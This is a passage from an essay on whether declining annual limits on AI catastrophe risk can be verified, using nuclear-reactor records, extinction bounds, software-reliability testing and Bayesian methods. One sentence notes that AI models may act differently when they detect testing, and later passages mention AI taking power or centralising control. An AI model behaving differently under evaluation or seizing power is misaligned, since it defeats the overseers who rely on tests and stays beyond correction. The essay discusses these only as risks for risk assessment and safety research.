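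Even this calculation treats all reactors as interchangeable, regardless of design or site, and makes no distinction between today's reactors and those of 1979. Apostolakis considers the assumption invalid. He compares it with estimating a US president's occupational risk from four assassinations in 211 years, which gives 1.9% a year, or 48 times a firefighter's risk. Nobody would take that as a modern president's risk. He also asks his audience to imagine an astronaut about to fly after five similar missions, one of which failed. The failure rate is one in five whether the first or the last mission failed, but the astronaut would want to know which. After Three Mile Island, regulators changed the requirements for cooling water, relief valves, operator training and much else, so a record that includes the accident partly describes plants that no longer exist.

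The result also depends on what one counts. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) collects estimates of core-damage frequency from worldwide experience, ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 20 in 10,000. The highest comes from counting the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as independent events among only boiling-water reactors with similar containments. Counting Fukushima once, among all the world's power reactors, gives an estimate a tenth as high.

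The United States has never had the worse kind of accident, a large release of radioactivity before people can evacuate. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 7.8 in 10,000 for that record. Apostolakis shows a 95th percentile of 1.2 in 10,000 from the same zero events, which is more than six times lower. The difference comes from the starting beliefs in the Bayesian calculation, and Siu and colleagues warn that such estimates are especially uncertain when nothing has happened yet. AI is in the same position, but its record is much shorter and its systems change far more from year to year than reactors do.

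### The longest record

For human extinction from natural causes, the record is long enough to support a small bound. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate is μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt), as in the rule of three. Humanity would have had less than one chance in a million of lasting this long at a rate above 1 in 14,000, and less than one chance in ten at a rate above 1 in 87,000. If the record is extended to the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the one-in-ten standard gives 1 in 870,000, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

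The one-in-ten cutoff corresponds to 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the rule of three gives an upper bound on annual extinction risk of 1 in 67,000 for *Homo sapiens* and 1 in 670,000 for the genus. Two million years of survival are therefore not enough to verify that the annual risk is as low as one in a million.

The method's advantage over adding up known hazards is that it covers causes nobody has thought of. If some unknown natural process often wiped out species like ours, it would probably have done so already. But this holds only for dangers that were present throughout the record and have not grown since. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that no similar guarantee is possible for risks our ancestors did not face, such as human-caused climate change and nuclear or biological warfare. AI is also a risk our ancestors did not face.

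Humanity's survival so far also seems to prove little about the risk of extinction. Only survivors can check the record, so they will find no extinction in it, however high the risk was. Reactor records don't have this problem to the same degree, because engineers can look back on an accident after it happens.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters for natural risks by adding a second random event to their model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past. If that ability arises by chance in a single step, the bias is small. Even when the step is extremely unlikely in any given year, the one-in-ten bound rises only from 1.2 to 1.9 in 100,000. Under a high extinction rate, the few species that developed this ability would have done so unusually fast and would see a short past behind them, whereas humans see a long one. The argument fails if the ability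 always takes a fixed time to develop, say 195,000 years, because every species able to study its past would then have a long record, most of it uninformative. They consider a fixed time implausible because biological and cultural change always involves some luck.

Whether the years without a catastrophe since AI arrived are evidence of low extinction risk depends on what one assumes. The method of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumes only that humanity got as far as being able to do science. People could already do that when AI arrived, so the years since then count in full. If one instead assumes that somebody is alive today to do the calculation, those years provide no evidence about extinction. That second view seems too strong, since a person who enters a dangerous year unsure of surviving does learn something by surviving it. Still, an assessor who relies on survival as evidence has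 to choose between the two views. The problem is much smaller for catastrophes that leave most people alive, such as one that kills a tenth of humanity. On either view, with only a decade or so of record, the bound would be too high to verify a strict ceiling.

### Testing instead of waiting

Engineers who build aircraft controls can't wait for a long record either, so they run the system and look for failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated what such testing would require. Suppose the software's probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. If it just meets that requirement, the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testers who run 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one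 failure is too few to judge reliably whether the software meets the requirement. Such systems are so expensive that testers rarely run more than ten copies.

Repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement would also take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's probability of failing per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. Assuming that a curve fitted to these data would hold down to the required rate, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. A third approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine their outputs by vote, so that the system fails only if several versions fail together. The reliability calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and confirming this at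 such low failure rates would take an infeasible amount of testing.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can check quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years shrinks to 16 days. Popular AI systems receive inputs far more often. If people use a system a billion times a year and the annual ceiling is one in ten thousand, the chance of a catastrophe per use has to stay below one in 10 trillion. By the rule of three, verifying that takes 30 trillion tests without a failure, which is 30,000 years' worth of use. Copies of an AI model are much cheaper to run than flight computers, so enough computing power might conceivably make that many tests possible. But each test would also have to reproduce conditions in which a catastrophe could begin, and somebody or something would have to recognise it beginning.

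*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion but does not infer that very strict targets are meaningless. Even at a limit of one failure per billion flight-hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

A command and control system illustrates the limits of testing. After programmers had fixed 40 failures, which took 6,380 units of testing time, the estimated time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 fixes and 74,364 units of testing, the estimate was 1,054 units. Testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. This happens because the faults that cause failures most often show up first. Each remaining fault causes failures only rarely, so it takes longer to find, and removing it helps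 less. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and only another long run of the system can give confidence in the repair. Retraining an AI model raises the same worry on a larger scale, because it can change the model's behaviour in areas far from the problem that prompted it.

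Littlewood and Strigini add that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability one can verify, though not by enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

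All of these calculations assume that testing resembles use. Ladkin and Littlewood require future inputs to have the same distribution as those in the record, and testers to detect every failure. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. A customer's inputs might match the historical ones except for that combination, and the software would then fail in service despite a perfect record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals and had taken steps to avoid it. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. AI models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and then no number of passed tests can bound the risk in use.

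### What prior confidence can add

An assessor usually knows something about a system before she sees any results, perhaps that its team developed it carefully or that similar systems have done well. In Bayesian inference she expresses this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience may be too optimistic. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend, considers every prior that agrees with them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of those priors would give.

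Say she is 90% confident at the outset that the annual risk is no more than one in 100,000, and she wants to be 95% confident that it is no more than one in ten thousand. The worst prior she has to consider puts 90% of the probability exactly at one in 100,000 and the other 10% just above one in ten thousand, where an unsafe system is hardest to expose. After T clean years her confidence is

0.9e^(−T/100,000) / [0.9e^(−T/100,000) + 0.1e^(−T/10,000)]

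Her confidence reaches 95% after about 8,300 clean years, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If she had started at 50%, she would need about 33,000 years. Ten clean years raise her confidence only from 90% to 90.01%, so on any realistic timescale, nearly all of it comes from what she believed at the start.

She has also assumed that each clean year is an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens if she doubts this. Their model includes the probability that a test fails and the probability that a failure follows a failure. At the extreme, a failure always follows a failure and a success always follows a success, so the first result determines all the others. A system that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 would then have almost a 99.99%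 chance of passing every test, whether there were ten tests or ten million. Tests could keep succeeding like this because they are unrepresentatively easy, or because the testers' method of detecting failures doesn't work.

Salako and Zhao gave their imaginary assessors 5% confidence that the tests were linked in this direction. If the assessors ignored this possibility, their confidence climbed towards certainty as clean tests accumulated. If they included it, their worst-case confidence rose more slowly, peaked and then fell towards zero. The same happens in the annual example if half of the 10% represents a system that exceeds the ceiling but is almost certain to have clean years for some reason unrelated to safety. The assessor's confidence then peaks just under 93%, after about 22,000 years, and never reaches 95%. After 300,000 clean years it is below 50%, because by then even a system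 with a risk of one in 100,000 would probably have failed, so linked years are the better explanation for the clean record.

The decline occurs in the worst case and isn't inevitable. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results suggesting that doubt about independence does much less damage if the assessor assigns some probability to the software having no faults. Doing so is reasonable for a program with a narrow specification, but harder to defend for a large AI model, which has no complete specification to define what counts as a fault. Their statistical model also leaves out software updates, which can add faults partway through a record.

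Later work has extended the method without removing the problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found cases in which seeing a few failures justifies more confidence than seeing none, because a perfect run can be a sign that the tests are correlated. They found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed, and that without enough initial confidence, even favourable tests will eventually lower it. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest probability that software will complete a given number of future uses without failing. They point out that the most conservative prior for this claim differs from the one for an upper bound on the failure rate. A regulator who asks for a conservative assessment therefore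 has to specify which claim it should be conservative about.

### Calculated risks and flawed arguments

The remaining option is to calculate the risk from its parts. Apostolakis prefers this for reactors because a calculation can describe the plant as it is now. Engineers list the sequences of events that could damage the core, estimate how often each would happen from the failure rates of individual components, and add up the frequencies. For 61 American reactors, the results range from about 4 to 130 in a million per year, with a mean of 47 in a million. That mean is less than a fifth of the figure from the accident record, but the record doesn't rule it out, because if the mean were right, there would still have been about a one in six chance of at least one core-damage event in 3,839 reactor-years.

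Such a model can estimate smaller risks from data on component failures than it could from the record of whole plants. Engineers can pool these data across the industry because, according to Siu and colleagues, treating components as interchangeable is approximately valid. Models of AI catastrophe have little data of this kind and rely mostly on expert guesses, such as Righetti's estimate of how many people with a science degree would try to make a virus.

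Even good inputs can't make up for an accident pathway that the analysis omits. According to Siu and colleagues, published ranges for core-damage frequency typically span a factor of ten or more, yet they usually cover only uncertainty about the inputs and exclude uncertainty about the models and about accidents outside their scope. The first major American reactor study contained only a cursory analysis of fire risk, and detailed fire models followed after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. Around 1990, a French study found that the risk while a reactor is shut down or at low power could be comparable to the risk at full power, so an analysis of full power alone could have missed about half of the total.

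Toby Ord, one of the three researchers behind the natural-extinction bound, worked with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg on how to allow for such mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument for a low risk is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, weighted by the probability that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, weighted by the probability that it is flawed. The risk may be low even if the argument is flawed, because the conclusion may be right by luck. P(X|not A) is the probability one would assign to the catastrophe after learning that the argument was flawed.

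Suppose an argument puts the annual risk at one in a million, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and leaves a risk of 1% if it is. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possible flaw. Reworking the calculation until it yields one in a billion would only bring the total down to 10 in a million, because the second term wouldn't change. To bring the total below a ceiling, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk in that case has to be below the ceiling too. With the same 1% and a ceiling of one in ten thousand, the argument may have slightly less than a 1% chance of being flawed. At one in a million, the chance of a flaw has to be below 1 in 10,000, and few arguments about a new technology can claim that. The 1% is open to dispute as well. It has to come from outside the argument, which in practice means from the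 forecasts that disagree so widely.

(A Bayesian upper bound treats the flaw differently. An assessor who is 99.9% sure of the argument can say with 95% confidence that the risk is at most one in a million, even though the probability she gives to a catastrophe is eleven times higher.)

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examines physicists' attempts to verify a tiny risk. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself and consume the Earth. Two groups assessed the risk using natural records far longer than any human one. If such particles were possible, cosmic rays should have been making them for billions of years, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars do not turn into strange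 matter at any noticeable rate. One group concluded the risk over the collider's ten-year run was below 2 in 100 million. The other gave several bounds, from 1 in 100,000 down to 2 in 100 billion.

That second range spans a factor of 500,000 entirely because the assumptions about how strangelets would form and behave differ. Neither group said how confident one could be in those assumptions. Kent argues that without such confidence nobody can validly infer a very small bound. In the formula's terms, the groups calculated P(X|A) but left out P(not A).

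Kent also found that both groups had misread their own results. The first group said its bound showed that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade adds up to an expected one catastrophe over those 50 million decades, so the bound was compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth. The second group at first described a bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but dropped the phrase after Kent objected.

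Kent stresses that a bound on the collider's risk is not an estimate of it, and that the risk was exactly zero if current theory is right. But he thinks the bounds were too weak to reassure anyone by themselves. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing all 6 billion people then alive corresponds to an expected 120 deaths, and he doubts that the experiment would have gone ahead if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He argues, by analogy with British limits on radioactive waste, that an acceptable risk of killing everyone should be far below one in 10^15 a year, though he accepts that the benefits of research might justify a looser limit.

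The physicists also had strong theoretical reasons to think that killer strangelets could not exist. If this argument and the one based on the Moon and the stars each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both failed would be one in a million. But Kent points out that the two arguments were connected, because the bounds from the Moon and the stars relied on theoretical assumptions of their own. If the theory were wrong, the bounds might not hold either.

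## When a declining ceiling becomes too small to verify

Once the smallest verifiable risk is known, simple arithmetic gives the year in which a declining ceiling drops below it. Let c be the ceiling in the first year, v the smallest verifiable risk, and r the ratio of each year's ceiling to the previous one (in this formula r is not an annual risk). The ceiling in year n is c × r^(n−1), which is less than v when

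n > 1 + ln(c/v) / ln(1/r)

The crossing year is the first whole number above the right-hand side, or year 1 if c is already below v. In the running example, c is 1% and r is one half. The ceiling becomes too small to verify in year 2 if v is 1%, in year 5 if v is 0.1%, and in year 8 if v is 0.01%. Evidence that can verify a ceiling ten times lower therefore delays the crossing by only three or four years.

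| First ceiling | Ratio | Sum of all ceilings | Crossing year, v = 1% | v = 1 in 1,000 | v = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 20% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 1.3% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 2% | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 10% | 2 | 23 | 45 |
| 0.2% | 0.9 | 2% | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| 0.02% | 0.99 | 2% | 1 | 1 | 70 |

If the ceiling halves every year, starting ten times higher keeps it verifiable for about three more years. A slower decline can keep it verifiable for decades longer, but either the total rises or the ceiling has to start lower. In the last two rows, the total stays at 2% but the ceilings start below 1%, so an assessor who can't verify anything smaller than 1% could never check them.

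Whatever the choice of c and r, the number of years with a ceiling of v or more can't exceed the total divided by v, because each such year uses up at least v of the total. With a total of 2%, the maximum is 2 years if v is 1%, 20 years if v is one in a thousand, and 200 years if v is one in ten thousand. To get all 200 years, a regulator would have to hold the ceiling at exactly one in ten thousand throughout and then permit no risk at all.

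Toby Ord gives an example of a declining schedule, though it covers all existential risk, not just risk from AI. In a passage quoted in the forum post *what is existential security*, he calls for a "strict risk budget" over humanity's whole future. If the risk were 1% in the first century and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. But 1% a century is about one in ten thousand a year, so an assessor who can only verify risks down to one in a thousand a year could not check even the first century of this schedule.

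### The promised total and the certified total

Suppose an assessor can verify one in a thousand. In the running example she can certify the first four ceilings, which add up to 1.875%. From year 5 the schedule permits only another 0.125% for all time, but the most she can certify is that each year's risk is no higher than 0.1%. Over a century, the limits she can certify add up to

1.875% + 96 × 0.1% ≈ 11.5%

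which is nearly six times the promised 2%, and the sum grows by another 0.1% every year. If the true risk were at these limits, the chance of a catastrophe would be 10.9% within a century and 64% within a thousand years.

| Smallest verifiable risk | Certified total, 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small enough for every ceiling | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 11.9% |
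| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 11.5% | 101% |
| 1% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

The developers may be meeting every ceiling, which would keep the true total at or below 2%, but nobody can show that they are. A declining schedule has a finite total only because its later ceilings keep shrinking, and those later ceilings are too small to verify.

### Why a clean record cannot keep up

So far v has been constant, but it shrinks as the track record gets longer. By the rule of three, t clean years are enough to verify an annual risk of about 3/t. A ceiling that halves every year falls much faster than that, and even a gentler schedule cannot stay above 3/t and still have a finite total.

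Let B be the total, and suppose the ceiling never rises from one year to the next. Every ceiling in the first t years is then at least as high as the ceiling in year t, which we can call c(t). So t × c(t) is at most B, and

c(t) ≤ B/t

If the yearly ceilings total 2%, the ceiling in year t is at most 0.02/t, and the upper bound that t clean years give for annual risk is 150 times that. A clean record that begins with the schedule therefore cannot by itself verify the ceiling in any year, whatever the schedule's shape.

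A longer record or a larger total only delays the point at which the ceilings become too small to verify. Three hundred clean years before the schedule began would verify the running example's first ceiling of 1%, but not the second. The second half of the first t years contains about t/2 ceilings, each at least c(t), so their sum is at least (t/2) × c(t). Because the total is finite, this sum shrinks towards zero as t grows, and so does t × c(t). With h clean years before the schedule begins, the record's bound is 3/(t + h), and t times that bound approaches 3. The ceiling therefore eventually falls below the bound and stays there, and the ratio of the bound to the ceiling grows without limit.

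The result that t × c(t) tends to zero is called Olivier's theorem. Niculescu and Prăjitură (2012), in *Some open problems concerning the convergence of positive series*, recount that Olivier also claimed the converse in 1827 and Abel refuted it a year later. Abel's counterexample, with terms 1/(t ln t), meets Olivier's condition but has an infinite sum. So a ceiling may fall ever further below the record's bound and still permit unlimited total risk.

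The sum of 3/t is also infinite, so regulators can't solve the problem by setting each year's ceiling at whatever level they can verify from the record. After ten clean years, the bounds for the next hundred years add up to more than 7, and a bound above 1 doesn't limit a probability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find the same boundary in their economic model. In one version, the best policy lowers the hazard only in proportion to 1/t, so humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

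The proof holds at any confidence level, since using 99% only replaces the 3 with 4.6. If the ceiling may rise in some years, the result is slightly weaker. *The ideal test for the divergence of a series* (Filipów, Kwela and Tryba, 2023) gives a version for this case. The ceiling can be large enough to verify in some years, but these years must be so rare that their reciprocals have a finite sum. For a total of 2%, the reciprocals can add up to at most 1/150, so the first such year can't come before year 150. Even reaching that limit would take an undesirable rule that forbids all risk for 149 years and then permits the whole 2% at once.

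The proof also assumes that old evidence remains valid, which favours the assessor. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which autonomous vehicles move to new driving conditions. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, adding 1,000 from the old ones raises the assessor's worst-case confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%, where it levels off. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises work by other researchers, who carry a safe record across a change by assuming that the change was an improvement. That is hard to assume about a new AI model when its greater capability is the main reason to worry about it. If assessors have to discard part of the record with each new model, the bound falls more slowly than 3/t.

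### Evidence that improves faster

To avoid the proof's conclusion, an assessor needs evidence that improves faster than a track record. Wider use might seem to provide it, because a system that more people use each year gains more than one year of operating experience per calendar year. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021) formalises a common practice in which developers first put a new system into limited use and hope that a clean record will justify more confidence.

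But wider use also creates more opportunities for a catastrophe. Suppose each use carries the same small risk. If the number of uses per year grows in proportion to t, the bound on the risk per use falls like 6/t², which has a finite sum. The annual bound, however, is the per-use bound multiplied by the number of uses that year, or about 6/t, which is higher than with constant use. If use doubles every year, the annual bound doesn't fall at all.

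No other pattern of growth avoids this. If u(t) is the number of uses in year t and U(t) is the number of all uses up to the end of that year, the bound on the annual risk is at least 3 × u(t)/U(t). A lemma of Abel's, which Niculescu and Prăjitură also give, implies that these bounds have an infinite sum if U(t) grows without limit. A clean record can therefore support a finite bound on total risk only if total use is finite, which in practice means phasing the technology out.

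An assessor can run more tests without exposing the world to more risk. If she doubled the cumulative number of clean tests every year while use stayed constant, her bound would halve every year and keep pace with the running example. This might work for a while if the tests resembled real use and could detect every way a catastrophe could begin.

The chance that her argument is flawed would also have to keep shrinking. Suppose the annual risk is 1% if the argument is wrong. Even if the risk is zero when the argument is right, the overall risk meets the ceiling only if the chance of a flaw is below 1 in 128 in year 8 and below 1 in 16,384 in year 15.

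Experience reduces such doubt slowly. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) calculates that assessors who start with 80% confidence in a limit of one accident per 100,000 uses need 1,000 uses without an accident before they can believe that the expected risk per use is below one in 10,000. The paper recommends arguments with fallback claims, each of which limits the risk if the previous one is false. This approach is more promising for AI because it lowers the risk that remains when an argument fails, rather than relying only on making failure less likely. Still, someone would have to find new fallbacks, or better support for the old ones, every year.

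An assessor might also start out believing, say with 90% confidence, that the risk is exactly zero. In the worst case, her remaining 10% is on a risk just above the bound she wants to verify. After t clean years, she can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 0.75/t. This bound is four times lower than the one the rule of three gives, but its sum over all years is still infinite. She could certify every ceiling only if she began at least 95% confident that the risk is zero, in which case she would not need the record.

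However, her belief in zero risk limits the total directly. If she is 90% sure that a catastrophe can't happen, the probability that one ever will is at most 10%, no matter how long the future lasts. She would need to be 98% sure to support the running example's total this way. In an example by Salako and Zhao, the assessor is only 70% confident that a nuclear safety system has no faults, even though the system is simple enough that it could have none.

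### Are the early years enough?

One might reply that being unable to verify the later ceilings hardly matters. The first four years of the running example account for 94% of the risk it permits, and an assessor who can verify a risk as low as one in a thousand can check the ceilings for all four. All later years together permit only 0.125 percentage points of risk.

This reply is right over a short horizon. If the schedule only has to cover ten years before another arrangement takes over, the assessor can certify a total risk of at most 2.5% instead of 2%. But the certified total passes 4%, twice the schedule's limit, in year 26. If she can verify risks as low as 0.01%, this doesn't happen until year 209, so a government planning for the next few decades could reasonably ignore the later ceilings. If she can verify only 1%, the total passes 4% in year 5. And if her only evidence is ten years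 without a catastrophe, she can't check the early ceilings either.

The 94% also depends on how fast the ceiling falls. The first n years contain a share of the total equal to 1 − r^n. If the ceiling falls by only a tenth each year, the first four years contain 34%.

More importantly, the 94% describes how the rule distributes permitted risk across the years, and the actual risk may be distributed quite differently. If the true risk from year 5 onwards were 0.09% a year, the assessor would see nothing wrong at the level she can verify, but the chance of a catastrophe over those 96 years would be 8.3%, when the rule permits only 0.125%. The true risk in those years would have to average less than about 1 in 48,000 a year to add no more than a tenth of the promised total for the century.

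AI risk might well fall as low as the ceiling requires. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish *state risk*, which depends on a society's level of technology, from *transition risk*, which comes from developing new technology. If the danger from AI is mostly transition risk and the transition ends, later risk could be close to zero even if nobody has verified it. Ord similarly suggests that there may be only a limited number of new man-made risks, or that technology may reach a limit after which no more appear. He adds that some work done now, such as building institutions to manage risk, would keep reducing it for centuries.

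If state risk dominates, very little of the total risk may fall in the early years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate all man-made existential risk with a hazard that is about 0.1% a year today, keeps rising for about 25 years and then declines. In their simulation, humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.43. The next ten years contribute only 0.011, less than 3% of that. The simulation is not a forecast, since they chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see. But the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel did not expect a steep decline in AI risk either. Its median expert estimates imply a risk of roughly 6 in 10,000 a year for 2051–2100. At that rate, those fifty years alone would add about 3%, more than the total allowed for all time in the running example, although the risk in each year would be below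 one in a thousand.

People who care most about the very long run have particular reason to take the later ceilings seriously. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophical paper on the value of preventing existential catastrophes, considers a world that faces a 20% risk in each of two dangerous centuries and a lower, constant risk after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 1.6 centuries of human existence if the later risk is 1% per century, but 160 centuries if it is 0.01%. These later risks are about one in ten thousand and one in a million per year, which the running example's ceiling passes in years 8 and 15. So if early safety is valuable because it protects a long future, most of that value depends on keeping later risks far below what anyone can now verify.

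The paper argues that we should doubt risk will fall so far until someone gives a better explanation of why it would. People who think risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will probably be even more powerful. The paper sets aside one possible explanation, that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage such risks.

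## Judging compliance on a point estimate

When an assessor cannot verify that the annual risk is below the ceiling, the regulator can still ask for her best estimate and compare that with the ceiling. This *point estimate* is a single number that represents an uncertain risk. The rule has to specify which number to use, because the usual choices can differ more than tenfold, enough to reverse the verdict on the same evidence.

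### The mean, the median and the most likely value

Suppose a regulator asks five assessors for the annual risk, and they answer 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The arithmetic mean is

(0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 + 0.000001) / 5 ≈ 0.0022

or 2.2 in 1,000. The median, which is the middle answer, is 1 in 10,000. With a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, the developers fail on the mean by a factor of more than two and pass on the median by a factor of ten. If the five kept giving the same answers under the running example, the developers would first fail in year 4 on the mean and in year 8 on the median.

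The same choice arises with a single assessor who is unsure of the risk. Analysts often describe such doubt with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. If the median is m and the natural logarithm of the risk has standard deviation σ, then

mean = m × e^(σ²/2) and most likely value = m × e^(−σ²)

σ increases with the error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. The table shows the result for a median of 1 in 10,000, with risks in chances per 10,000.

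| Error factor | Most likely value | Median | Mean | Percentile at which the mean falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 1 | 1.3 | 63rd |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1 | 2.7 | 76th |
| 30 | 0.014 | 1 | 8.5 | 85th |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 1 | 50 | 92nd |

Greater uncertainty raises the mean and lowers the most likely value, even if the median stays the same. A company judged on the most likely value would therefore benefit from telling its assessor less. The most likely value also depends on the scale. If the assessor plots the same beliefs against the logarithm of the risk, the peak moves to the median. A regulator therefore has good reasons to rule out the most likely value, which leaves the mean and the median.

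### The case for the mean

For a single year, the mean of the assessors' answers is the probability of catastrophe given the available evidence. Suppose the regulator thinks that one of the five assessors is right and that each is equally likely to be the one. The probability of a catastrophe is then the sum of one fifth of each answer, which is the mean. Similarly, someone who picks at random from five lotteries whose chances of winning match the five answers will win with a probability of 2.2 in 1,000, which is the mean chance rather than the median.

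The assessors may not be like five lotteries, because they may have different evidence rather than rival theories. If two of them have each found a separate reason to think the risk is low, someone who knows both reasons should perhaps give a lower estimate than either of them did, and averaging their estimates can't produce one.

Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean, which here is the fifth root of the product of the answers, or 1 in 10,000. Its advantage over the arithmetic mean is that, when probabilities are small, pooling the answers and then updating on new evidence gives almost the same result as updating first and then pooling.

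But the geometric mean is very sensitive to the lowest answer. If the least worried assessor said one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the geometric mean would fall 16-fold, to about 6 in a million, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. If she said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others said. Disagreement about AI risk also seems to come more from rival theories than from people having different evidence, since forecasters who spent weeks exchanging arguments stayed far apart. So treating the assessors as rival hypotheses seems about right, though whether to weight them equally is a separate question.

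The mean has to include doubt about the reasoning as well as about the inputs. In the earlier example of an argument that might be flawed, the mean is the 11 in a million probability of catastrophe, not the calculated risk of one in a million.

The mean also preserves the limit on total risk. Let the mean in year n, given the evidence at that time and no catastrophe so far, be mₙ. The probability that a catastrophe first happens in year n is at most the highest value mₙ could take, which the rule keeps below the ceiling cₙ. Adding up the years gives the same bound as before, the sum of the ceilings, and nobody needs to know the true annual risks. This bound holds for someone who accepts the assessor's probabilities, but it is unreliable if those are badly wrong.

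A rule based on the median gives no such guarantee. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 40% chance that AI carries an annual risk of 10% indefinitely, and a 60% chance that it carries none. Her median is zero, and it stays zero in every later year, because each year without a catastrophe makes the safe possibility more likely. The developers therefore meet every ceiling when judged on her median, even though her probability of an eventual catastrophe is 40%, twenty times the total risk allowed in the running example. Her mean in the first year is 4%, so a rule based on the mean would stop them at once.

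Choosing a higher percentile doesn't remove the problem. If the dangerous possibility has a probability of only 4%, even the 95th percentile is zero, yet the eventual probability of catastrophe is 4%, still double the promised total. The mean would be within the ceiling for the first two years and exceed it in year 3, at 0.33% against a ceiling of 0.25%.

Reporting the mean honestly also keeps the safety margin visible. An assessor who distrusts her mean may be tempted to report a higher figure to be safe. If the people who estimate how many attackers there are, how capable they are and how much a model helps them each triple their figure, the product is 27 times their real estimate. If a regulator then makes the ceiling ten times stricter for the same reason, the total margin is 270-fold, which nobody chose. Or he may guess that assessors are padding their numbers and relax the ceiling,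 which leaves the public with too little protection when an assessor reports her real estimate. A society that wants to be more cautious can instead lower the ceiling, where everyone can see how cautious it is being.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to keep caution out of risk estimates and put it in the rules instead. In *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a guide for operators who want to change a licensed reactor, the NRC asks for calculations "as realistic as practicable". Its rules allow only small increases in risk and require reactors to run at a "prudent margin" above the legal minimum. The commission says it could have written more generous rules but chose stricter ones because of uncertainty and because new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry.

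### "Means are misleading"

Bates, a health economist, argues against using averages in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The essay uses a model in which AI catastrophe requires six steps. The first is that people have strong incentives to build and use highly capable AI, and the last is that such AI taking power from humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom called themselves experts, for the probability of each step given the ones before. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built.

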